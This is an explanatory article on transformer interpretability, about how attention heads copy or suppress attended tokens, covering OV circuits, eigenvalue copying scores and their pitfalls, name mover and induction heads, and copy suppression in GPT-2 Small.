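# Attention heads that copy the tokens they attend to and heads that suppress them

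## How an attention head reads and writes

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. At each point in a text, a head selects some of the earlier words, takes information from them, and adds it to the vector that the model keeps for the current word. This can change which word the model predicts next. Copying heads make a word from the context more likely to be predicted, while suppressing heads, which several papers call "negative heads", make a word from the context less likely. The same model can contain both kinds, and they can act on the same word in the same sentence.

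Whether a head copies or suppresses the tokens it attends to depends on the sign of some numbers in a product of matrices. A little linear algebra shows where that sign can and can't come from.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the models that researchers have analyzed most thoroughly, the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix, W_E, holds one column of numbers for each token, with several hundred numbers per column in a small model. The model starts by looking up the column for each token of the text.

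The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward layer that processes each position separately. Every head and feed-forward layer reads from the vectors and adds its output to them instead of replacing them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, this vector is the original embedding plus the sum of the components' outputs.

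The unembedding matrix W_U turns that final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Since W_U is linear, the logits are a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split any prediction into contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the embedding.

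Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A head that adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" therefore makes "Mary" more likely only if it adds less than 2, on the whole, to the logits of the other tokens.

(Real transformers also rescale the residual stream each time a component reads it, an operation called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues fold most of it into the neighbouring weight matrices. What remains is division by a positive number that varies from position to position, and that can change the size of a head's effect on the logits but not its sign.)

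### The head equation

Call the current position t, and let s stand for any position up to and including t. The residual stream at s is x_s. A head first applies a matrix W_V to each x_s, which gives a short "value" vector. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors, with an attention weight A_ts on position s. Finally a matrix W_O expands the average back to full width, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at t. The two matrices act one after the other on the same vector, so one can multiply them together in advance into W_OV = W_O W_V. The whole output of the head at position t is then

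h_t = Σ_s A_ts W_OV x_s

with the sum running over all the source positions s.

The attention weights come from two other matrices, W_Q and W_K. W_Q turns the vector at t into a query, and W_K turns each x_s into a key. The dot product of the query and key gives the score for position s, and a softmax over these scores gives the weights. This part of the head is the QK (query-key) circuit, which determines how much the head attends to each position. The OV (output-value) circuit is the path through W_OV to the logits, and it determines what the head writes when it attends to a position.

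Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate a head's QK circuit, which sets its attention weights, from its OV circuit, which determines what it writes when it attends to a token. They imagine running a model on a text and recording every attention weight, then running it again with the weights fixed at their recorded values. If the model has attention heads and no feed-forward layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because only the OV circuits are left to compute.

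Because of this separation, the current token affects the head's output only through the size of A_ts, and doesn't change W_OV x_s. Elhage and colleagues found the resulting errors throughout their one-layer models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it writes the same thing whether it attends to "keep" from "in" or from "at".

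### The token-to-token matrix

W_OV maps one residual stream vector to another, which is hard for a person to read. Attaching the vocabulary at both ends makes it legible. Suppose the head puts all its attention on one position, and suppose that position holds nothing except the embedding of token i. That embedding is column i of W_E. The head multiplies it by W_OV, and the unembedding multiplies the result by W_U. Doing this for every token at once gives a single matrix:

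M = W_U W_OV W_E

M has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Column i lists the changes to all the logits when the head attends fully to token i, and the entry in row k of that column is the change to the logit of token k. The diagonal entry, in row i of column i, is therefore what token i does to itself. A copying head has large positive numbers along its diagonal and a suppressing head has large negative ones. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their version of M is the transpose of this one and their rows are columns here. The diagonal is the same either way.)

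Suppose a head's column for "Mary" has +4 in the row for "Mary", +1 in the row for "Maria" and zeros elsewhere. If the head puts an attention weight of 0.5 on "Mary", it adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "Maria". If the signs in the column were reversed, the same attention would subtract those amounts.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a diagonal entry is only meaningful relative to the rest of its column. For example, an entry of −3 in a column of −3s would leave the probabilities unchanged. This is a good reason to check the diagonal entry's rank within its column as well as its sign, as *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) does for a suppressing head.

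M is enormous, with about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000, but it has very little freedom. The value vector is a bottleneck. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied it has 64 entries, and everything the head moves has to pass through it, so M has rank at most 64. A perfect copying matrix would raise each token and leave all the others alone, which makes it a multiple of the identity matrix, and for that it would need rank 50,000. No head can hold such a thing, and no head can hold its negative either. A head that copies or suppresses thousands of different tokens has to do it approximately, with effects that spill over from one token to its neighbours. This fits what Elhage and colleagues saw in the weights: their copying heads raised the attended token most, and similar tokens to a lesser extent. (Low rank also leaves M with at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues,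 which makes eigenvalue tests for copying cheap to run.)

Some models need an adjustment to the formula. For GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues replace the raw embedding with an "effective embedding", the token's vector after the first feed-forward layer. That layer seems to act as part of the embedding. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in initial tests on one task that GPT-2 Small still performed well when they removed any single feed-forward layer except the first.

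Even with this fix, M is an idealisation that describes what a head does to bare tokens. In real text, a head spreads its attention over several positions, and by the middle layers each position holds much more than its own token's identity, because earlier components have written to it. One therefore has to check whether the head does the same thing on ordinary prompts.

### Where a minus sign can come from

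A softmax produces the attention weights, so each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights from any one position sum to 1. A head can attend to "Mary" strongly or hardly at all, but it cannot give "Mary" a negative weight such as -0.5.

Each source position contributes A_ts times W_OV x_s to the head's output. The attention weight A_ts is never negative, so it can scale W_OV x_s but can't reverse its sign. If attending to a token lowers its logit, attending more lowers it further, and attending less brings the effect towards zero. The sign of what a head writes therefore has to come from the OV circuit. A head whose diagonal entry for "Mary" is positive can't suppress "Mary" in the next sentence by attending differently. Its effect could still change because x_s may carry contextual information besides the token, but that change would also be on the OV side of the equation.

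The attention weights also have to sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. When a head has nothing relevant to attend to, it seems to put its attention on a token that adds little to its output. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. When there is no earlier occurrence, an induction head attends to the first token of the text, whose value vector is small, so the head writes almost nothing.

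This holds for standard softmax attention, but not for every design. The newer Differential Transformer computes two softmax patterns for each head and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first, so the resulting weights can be negative. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained a model of this type and found that it gave negative weights to a substantial fraction of the tokens in its context. In one example, where a sentence contains two names, the model gives a negative weight to the name that is the wrong answer, while ordinary softmax attention gives that name a high positive weight. Following earlier work, they argue that in ordinary attention the OV matrix must also filter out what the attention pattern could not reject. A few hand-picked attention maps are weak evidence that trained models divide the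 work this way. But softmax weights cannot be negative, so in a standard transformer, a head that subtracts must have the subtraction built into its output weights.

### The indirect object task

Kong and colleagues took their two-name sentence from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang and colleagues made standard and that provides much of the evidence about both kinds of head. The model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and has to supply the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and ran them through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

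Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Any shift common to both names cancels out, and each head's direct contribution becomes a single number, positive if it favours "Mary" and negative if it favours "John". Over 100,000 examples the mean logit difference was 3.56. At that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. But it gave that name an average probability of only 49%, so close to half of the probability went to words that were neither name. The logit difference doesn't measure the probability of those other words, or the effect of a head that raises both names equally.

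Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted by role. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and write the information that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads provide the same signal by another route, with help from heads that attend to the previous token. S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John", move this information to the end of the sentence and write it into the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name to the output. Backup name mover heads take over some of this copying if the regular name movers are removed. Two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names just as the name movers do but lower their logits, which on this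 task makes the right answer less likely.

Suppression works through different halves of the head equation in S-inhibition heads and negative name movers. An S-inhibition head changes the attention weights of other heads through their QK circuits, and can at most bring a weight down towards zero. A negative name mover lowers the logit of a name through its own OV circuit.

### Measuring and removing a head

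Judging whether a head "favours" a token requires separating what the head writes from how the rest of the model responds. A head's direct effect is the change its own output makes to the logits, leaving aside its influence on later components. The simplest way to calculate it is to multiply the head's output by W_U. Ferrando and colleagues also break this down by source position, which shows how much of the head's effect on the "Mary" logit came from attending to "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured direct effects by path patching, in which they swapped in the head's output from a different prompt, but only along routes to the logits that don't pass through other attention heads. Because these include routes through later feed-forward layers, their figures can differ somewhat from a plain multiplication by W_U.

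The logit lens applies W_U to the residual stream partway through the model. This gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers, and shows which tokens are already likely when a given head acts. It works well in GPT-2 Small, but Ferrando and colleagues note that it fails to produce plausible predictions in some other models.

Ablation replaces a head's output with something uninformative to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. For the indirect object task, they averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name the head writes but preserves the fact that it writes a name. Resample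 ablation uses the head's output on one other prompt instead. In both mean and resample ablation, the choice of reference prompts determines what information is removed. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over the original sentences, the average would still have carried the information that one of the names occurs twice, which is much of what the task requires.

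## Copying output circuits and the tests for them

Researchers have several tests for whether a head copies, and the same head can pass one and fail another. Some tests use only the head's weights, while others run the model on prompts and measure what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues, who proposed several of the weight tests, found it hard to settle on the right definition of copying because many slightly different ones are possible.

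### What counts as copying

In the token-to-token matrix M = W_U W_OV W_E, write M_ki for the entry in row k of column i, which is the change to the logit of token k when a head attends fully to token i. Let a be the head's attention weight on token i, and let p_k be the probability that the model would have given token k without the head. Attending to token i raises the probability of token i exactly when

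e^(a M_ii) > Σ_k p_k e^(a M_ki)

The right-hand side is an average over the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model already gave each token, so a positive diagonal entry doesn't guarantee that attending to a token makes it more likely. Suppose the column for "Mary" has +2 in the row for "Mary", +4 in the row for "Maria" and zeros elsewhere. Attending to "Mary" makes "Mary" more likely if the model was mostly predicting "the", but less likely if it was mostly predicting "Maria", because "Maria" gains more.

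Under a strict definition, a head copies token i if M_ii is the largest entry in column i. The existing prediction then doesn't matter, because the largest entry exceeds any average of the column. A looser definition requires only that M_ii exceed the column's mean. For suppression, M_ii must be the smallest entry under the strict definition, or below the mean under the looser one. Both definitions apply to one token at a time, and neither specifies how much of the vocabulary a head must copy to count as a copying head.

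The most direct test checks the sign and rank of each diagonal entry. In their one-layer attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found that the diagonal entries were strongly skewed toward positive values. They also suggest counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or how often it is among the k tokens whose logits it raises most. The looser count is useful because a vocabulary often contains several versions of the same word, with and without a capital or a leading space. A head that raises all the versions of "Mary" is surely copying, even if the wrong version ranks first.

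A head can copy most tokens but not all. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a small model with a single attention head and numbers as tokens. When the head attends to a number above 5, its largest effect is on that same number (the diagonal entry), but this isn't true for the lowest few numbers. The head also attends more to larger numbers, so it probably attends little to the ones it fails to copy. The diagonal alone wouldn't show this, because it doesn't account for how often the head attends to each token.

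### What the eigenvalues mean

Elhage and colleagues summarise M by its eigenvalues because a diagonal with 50,000 entries is awkward to compare across hundreds of heads. An eigenvector v of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. The combination raises its own logits if λ is positive and lowers them if λ is negative.

Consider a vocabulary of four tokens, "king", "man", "queen" and "woman". Suppose that attending to any of them adds 1 to the logits of both words of the same gender and subtracts 1 from the logits of the other two. The vector v = (1, 1, −1, −1) then satisfies Mv = 4v, and the other three eigenvalues are zero. The single positive eigenvalue reflects two groups of words, where attending to a word in either group raises the logits of that group and lowers those of the other. If the signs of M were reversed, the eigenvalue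 would be −4, and attending to "king" would lower the logits of "king" and "man" and raise those of "queen" and "woman".

Elhage and colleagues often saw heads somewhat like this in models slightly larger than their toy ones. These heads copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. The head in the four-word example passes the eigenvalue test perfectly but fails the strict diagonal test, because "king" raises "man" exactly as much as it raises itself. Whether this counts as copying depends on whether the term means copying a token or copying some property of it.

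Eigenvalues can also be complex, which usually indicates that the head maps one token to another. For example, an idealised head might raise the logit of "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday", "Wednesday" when it attends to "Tuesday", and so on around the week. Its seven eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a circle centred on zero and sum to zero, and it neither copies nor suppresses the token it attends to. Ferrando and colleagues describe similar "successor heads" in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, which raise the logit of the next item in a sequence such as the days or the months.

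The eigenvalue copying score combines all of this into one number:

score = Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|

The score is +1 when all non-zero eigenvalues are positive real numbers and −1 when they are all negative real numbers. For a complex eigenvalue, |λ| is its distance from zero. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, so their imaginary parts cancel in the sum. A pair such as 3 ± 4i adds 6 to the numerator and 10 to the denominator. The days-of-the-week head scores 0.

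### Why the trace, the diagonal and the eigenvalues agree

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it always equals the sum of the eigenvalues. For a two-by-two matrix [[a, b], [c, d]], with its rows in brackets, the eigenvalues are the roots of

λ² − (a + d)λ + (ad − bc) = 0

and the two roots of such an equation add up to a + d, which is the trace. The same argument works for a matrix of any size n. The eigenvalues are the roots of the polynomial det(λI − M). When one expands this determinant, the term in λ^(n−1) can come only from multiplying together all the diagonal factors (λ − M_11), (λ − M_22) and so on, because every other product leaves out at least two of them. The coefficient of that term is minus the sum of the diagonal. Writing the polynomial as (λ − λ_1)(λ − λ_2)…(λ − λ_n) instead gives minus the sum of the eigenvalues, so the two sums must be equal.

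The top of the eigenvalue copying score is therefore just the sum of the diagonal. This means that the score is positive exactly when the average token raises its own logit, and negative exactly when the average token lowers it. The bottom of the fraction adds a scale, so that one can compare heads with large and small weights. (It also removes any information about strength. A head whose matrix is a thousand times smaller gets the same score, even if it hardly affects the output.)

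The eigenvalues take little compute to find, even though M is large. M equals AB, where A = W_U W_O and B = W_V W_E. If ABv = λv and λ is not zero, multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA. For a head with 64-dimensional value vectors, BA is a 64 × 64 matrix, and Elhage and colleagues recommend using it in place of M, which is 50,000 × 50,000.

### Ten heads out of twelve

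A positive score has to be compared with what an untrained head would score. If random initialisation is as likely to produce a weight matrix as its negative, then M and −M are equally likely, and positive eigenvalues should be as common as negative ones on average. Elhage and colleagues compare OV circuits to Ginibre matrices, which have independent Gaussian entries. The eigenvalues of a real Ginibre matrix are distributed symmetrically about zero, and many are complex. The theory doesn't strictly apply to an OV circuit, which is a product of several matrices, but they found that the eigenvalues of their randomly initialised heads seemed to follow the same distribution.

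Training moved the heads well away from this baseline. In a one-layer attention-only model with 12 heads, 10 scored as significantly copying, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the matrices directly. If a coin toss decided the sign of each head's score, 10 or more of the 12 would be positive only about 2% of the time. The other two heads aren't necessarily suppressing heads, since a head whose output is unrelated to the attended token would score near zero.

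The result is good evidence that the model used attention mainly for copying, but the model is very small, with only one layer of attention heads and no feed-forward layers.

### Where the eigenvalue score misleads

A score of +1 doesn't guarantee that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

M = [[−1, −2], [4, 5]]

The matrix has trace 4 and determinant 3, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, the roots of λ² − 4λ + 3 = 0. Both are positive, so the score is +1, the highest possible. But the first column is (−1, 4), so attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 4, which is suppression on either definition.

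This can happen because of the eigenvectors, which are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −2), with eigenvalue 3, and point in nearly the same direction. The first token by itself, (1, 0), equals 2(1, −1) − (1, −2). M leaves (1, −1) unchanged but triples the subtracted vector, (1, −2), so the result is 2(1, −1) − 3(1, −2) = (−1, 4).

If M were symmetric, its eigenvectors would be at right angles and positive eigenvalues would force every diagonal entry to be positive or zero. But an OV circuit need not be symmetric. Elhage and colleagues point out that matrices like M are possible and describe positive eigenvalues as copying "on average". In the example, the second token's +5 outweighs the first token's −1. The same problem affects suppression. The matrix −M scores −1, yet attending to the first token raises that token's logit.

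Constant shifts can also distort the score. If every entry of a two-by-two M is −3, the eigenvalues are −6 and 0 and the score is −1, although the head has no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting each column's mean before running any of these tests removes the problem, and here it leaves a matrix of zeros.

Published descriptions of the score can add to the confusion. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls it the fraction of positive eigenvalues but reports a value of −0.65 for one QK circuit, and a fraction of a count cannot be negative. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as the number of positive real eigenvalues. Counting positive eigenvalues can give a very different result from the score. Suppose a head adds 10 to one token's logit when it attends to that token, subtracts 1 from the logit of each of three other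 tokens when it attends to them, and has no other effect. Its eigenvalues are 10, −1, −1 and −1. Only a quarter of them are positive, but the trace is 7 and the score is 7/13, or about 0.54. The head therefore appears to mostly suppress if judged by the count, but to mostly copy if judged by the trace or score. Both are reasonable summaries, but the count weights all eigenvalues equally, while the trace and score weight them by size.

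### The trace-based score in ReDeEP

This difference matters for *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), which studies why language models state falsehoods even when they have an accurate document to answer from. The researchers wanted a copying score for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat, but judged that finding eigenvalues would take too much computation in large models. They instead used the trace to estimate the proportion of positive eigenvalues, assuming that a positive trace means more positive than negative ones. A head with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 is a counterexample. The heavy computation was also avoidable, because value vectors in this model have 128 entries and so the eigenvalues come from a 128 × 128 matrix.

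Sun and colleagues refined the estimate with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which states that every eigenvalue lies in at least one of a set of disks in the complex plane. Each disk is centred on a diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. A disk can determine the sign of an eigenvalue only if its radius is smaller than the absolute value of its diagonal entry. This will rarely happen, because each row has tens of thousands of other entries. They then counted the outliers among the disks' edges, ranked the heads once by how few outliers they had and once by the absolute value of their trace, and added the two ranks.

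The most serious problem is that the score uses the absolute value of the trace. A head with a trace of −50 ranks as high on that part of the score as one with +50, so a strong suppressing head can appear near the top of a list of copying heads. How much this distorts the list depends on how many of the 1,024 heads have strongly negative traces.

Sun and colleagues found that heads associated with hallucination tended to have high copying scores, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 for two measures of that association. Adding noise to the attention of the top 32 heads also affected the model's loss more than adding it to matched heads in the same layers. These results may well be right, but the ranking ignores the sign of the trace, so they concern heads with a large trace of either sign. Sun and colleagues suggest that copy suppression heads might be removing information that copying heads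 had retrieved, but this ranking cannot separate the two kinds of head.

### Raw and effective embeddings

All of these tests need a vector for each token, and the choice of vector can reverse the verdict. In a one-layer attention-only model, heads read the raw embedding, so W_E is the right choice (apart from information about position). In GPT-2 Small, any head after the first layer reads a residual stream to which the first feed-forward layer has already added something. If e is the raw embedding of "Mary", f is what that layer adds, and u is the row of W_U for "Mary", then the diagonal entry for "Mary" is

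u W_OV (e + f) = u W_OV e + u W_OV f

Suppose the first part is −1 and the second is +4. The raw embedding gives −1, so the head appears to suppress "Mary", but the effective embedding gives +3, which makes it a copying head. The effective embedding is the better guide here because a head in layer 5 never receives e without f. The raw embedding is still correct for heads in the first layer, because they act before the feed-forward layer.

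Even the effective embedding leaves out what later layers write. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered analysing weights and eigenvalues much more complicated in large models with feed-forward layers, so they measured heads by their behaviour instead.

### Tests on names and random tokens

Wang and colleagues tested whether attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy names. They ran the model on sentences from the indirect object task and took the residual stream at each name after the first feed-forward layer. They multiplied this vector by a head's W_OV, which gives the head's output if it attends only to that name, and then applied the final layer normalisation and the unembedding. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples in which the original name's logit is among the five highest. All three name mover heads scored above 95%, while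 an average head scored below 20%.

For the two negative name movers, the same score is computed with the sign of W_OV reversed, so it measures how often the name is among the five tokens that the head lowers most. These heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Both versions of the test are needed because a low copy score could come from a suppressing head or from a head that has nothing to do with names. A high score in either version is strong evidence, since chance would put a given token in the top five of 50,000 only 0.01% of the time. However, the test covers only names, so it doesn't show what the head does with other tokens, such as "table" or "seven".

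*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) applies the test repeatedly during training to see whether name movers are copying at each stage. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) generalises it into an "OV score", which can look for a token other than the input token in the top five. Looking for the next number when the input is a number detects successor heads.

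Olsson and colleagues fed the model 25 random tokens instead of real text, leaving out the most and least common ones, and multiplied the head's output by W_U to find its direct effect on each logit. They subtracted the mean logit, set negative values to zero, and calculated what share of the remaining increase, among the tokens in the sample, went to the token the head was attending to. They averaged this share over 10 samples and rescaled it so that a head that raises only the attended token gets +1 and a head that raises only other tokens gets −1. In small attention-only models, this score correlated well with the eigenvalue copying score.

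Unlike with the eigenvalue score, a score of −1 here does not indicate suppression. Because the calculation discards negative values, a head that lowers the attended token's logit by 10 can get the same score as one that leaves it close to the mean and raises another token's logit. Finding suppressing heads this way would require first reversing the sign of the head's output, as Wang and colleagues did with W_OV.

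None of these tests shows that the model uses what the head writes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) adds an intervention on the value vector to test this. In a sentence where "John" appears twice, the experimenters replace the value vector at the first "John" with one from a different name, leaving the second "John" and the target words unchanged. If the head copies the identity stored at the position it attends to, its contribution should follow the new name, whereas it shouldn't change if the head only favours whichever name is repeated. The paper bases its causal claim about copying on this test and on replacing the heads' outputs, and treats scores decoded from the output as descriptive. That seems right, because one component of a head's output can look like a copied name while another produces the head's effect on behaviour.

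### One output circuit in several kinds of head

Copying is a property of the OV circuit. Heads with very different roles can have similar OV circuits and differ in where they attend.

The copying heads in one-layer models form what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current token and raises their logits. It has no information about how the earlier token was used, so it relies on which tokens usually follow which. Some of these heads deal with quirks of the vocabulary. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space may be one token, while "Ralph" without a space splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", the head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises "alph". The diagonal of M doesn't count this as copying because " Ralph" and "alph" are different tokens,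 even though the head is helping to repeat a name.

Induction heads need at least two layers in a standard transformer. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. A head in an earlier layer writes, at the position of "Smith", that the previous token was "Mary". The induction head's query at the second "Mary" matches that information, so the head attends to "Smith", and its copying OV circuit raises the logit of "Smith" as the next token. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token ("prefix matching") and raises that token's logit. They measure prefix matching on 25 random tokens repeated four times. Random sequences make this a hard test because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. In the two-layer model that Elhage and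 colleagues analyzed, every induction head had strongly positive OV eigenvalues.

Name movers attend to a name because of its role in the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that these heads' attention to the indirect object averaged 0.59. Over 500 prompts, how much a name mover attended to either name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much it wrote in the direction of that name's logit.

A copying score can't distinguish between these heads. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as a subset of copying heads, and identifying them requires a measurement of attention, such as the prefix-matching score. A copying OV circuit can also serve different kinds of behaviour. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, they found one head that copies literal text, with a copying score of 0.89, and another that follows corresponding words between English, French and German, with a score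 of 0.20. Both are induction heads by their definition. The translation head doesn't always raise the logit of the right word directly, and they guess that later layers have to process its output first.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied heads that copy whole words or names rather than single tokens. They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt contained a run of random tokens, then a multi-token expression such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), then the same random tokens again. At the last repeated random token, a head that copies token by token should help the model predict "w". A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely, one step before the model has to produce it.

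They tested this by patching. They replaced everything in the first half of a prompt with other tokens, so that there was nothing useful to copy, and then inserted one head's output from the intact prompt. The head's concept copying score is the average increase in the probability of the expression's second token, over 1,024 expressions. Its token copying score is the increase in the probability of the very next token when random tokens replace the expression. The two scores were uncorrelated, and their top-ranked heads hardly overlapped. As a control, they measured whether heads also raised the probability of the second of two random tokens. The largest such effects were at most a third the size of those for real expressions, so the concept heads were probably carrying units of meaning and not just several tokens at once.

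These heads also attend to different tokens. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window", while concept induction heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where earlier layers tend to have gathered its meaning. This is hard to fit into the definition based on M, because the column for "ane" describes the effect of a bare "ane", which has almost nothing to do with windows. A concept induction head could have an unremarkable diagonal in M and still copy "windowpane" well, since it copies context that M leaves out.

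(The patching scores have a different limitation. They include the responses of all later components, so a high token copying score shows that a head contributes to copying, but not that its own OV circuit raises the token.)

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over random documents. Given a list of ten words, the model had to produce a second list that translated them, gave synonyms or antonyms, changed their capitalisation or copied them exactly. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the concept heads impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Ablating the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense tokens but had little effect on the other tasks. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, as expected if it can copy them by either route.

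With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Under the same conditions, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop it was supposed to copy as an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

The concept heads seem to carry information that is largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted the outputs of its top 80 concept heads into a run on a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

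The two routes are less clearly separated in some cases. For single-token words, ablating concept heads still hurt translation more than exact copying, but the gap was smaller, and token heads may help with meaning for these words. Ablating token heads also gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B than in the other three models. Still, the ablations are good evidence that a model can copy a word's meaning through heads that it doesn't need for repeating the tokens. A test based on M's diagonal is suited to finding only the heads that copy tokens.

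## Copy suppression in one head of GPT-2 Small

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small is the suppressing head that researchers have studied most closely. It is one of the two negative name movers from the indirect object task, where it lowers the logit of the right name. That looks like a defect, and sentences about two people and a drink can't show whether the head is useful elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues therefore examined the head, which they call L10H7, on OpenWebText, an open replica of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They concluded that most of what it does there is a single algorithm, copy suppression, which has three steps:

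1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. L10H7's OV circuit lowers the token's logit.

In the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components copy "love" from the context. At the word "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, so GPT-2 Small predicts "war" instead. With L10H7 ablated, the model predicts "love" again.

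A negative diagonal in the token-to-token matrix M accounts for only the last step of copy suppression, in which the head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. Copy suppression also requires a QK circuit that picks out the context tokens the model is currently predicting. If a head with a negative diagonal attended to tokens the model wasn't predicting, it would lower logits that were already low, with almost no effect on the output.

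### A worked example

Suppose only three words could follow "All's fair in love and", and the earlier layers give "love" a logit of 3.0, "war" 2.5 and "peace" 0.5 (these numbers are invented). If L10H7 puts an attention weight of 0.5 on "love" and the diagonal entry for "love" is −3, the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5.

| Next word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
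|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3.0 | 0.59 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| war | 2.5 | 0.36 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| peace | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The head leaves the logit of "war" unchanged, but the probability of "war" rises from 0.36 to 0.67 because softmax redistributes the probability that "love" lost. Training minimises the loss, which is minus the natural log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "war", the loss falls by about 0.62, from 1.02 to 0.41, but if it is "love", the loss rises by 0.88, from 0.52 to 1.41.

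Whether the head lowers the average loss therefore depends on how often "love" is right. If that frequency is q, the average change in loss is 0.88q − 0.62(1 − q), which is zero when q is about 0.41. The model gave "love" a probability of 0.59, so suppression by this amount lowers the average loss only if the model was substantially overestimating "love".

The same holds in general. If token k comes next with frequency q_k and has logit z_k, the expected loss is

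ln Σ_k e^(z_k) − Σ_k q_k z_k

and its slope with respect to the logit of "love" is p − q, the model's probability for "love" minus the true frequency. Lowering the logit a little reduces the loss exactly when p is greater than q. A head that suppresses repeated words can thus only be useful if the rest of the model predicts those words too often.

McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 raises the loss on completions almost as often as it lowers it. Harmful effects are also common in heads that don't suppress. Almost every head in the last three layers has a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, and L8H10 and L9H5 are harmful on most completions even though they help on average.

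### When the head matters most

McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated L10H7 and ranked completions by the size of the effect. They then sampled from the top 5%, which accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a completion as copy suppression if it passed three checks, one for each step of the algorithm. First, a token from the context had to be among the model's top ten predictions just before L10H7, according to the logit lens. Second, that token had to be one of the two that the head attended to most. Third, it had to be one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. In total, 80% of the sampled completions passed all three checks.

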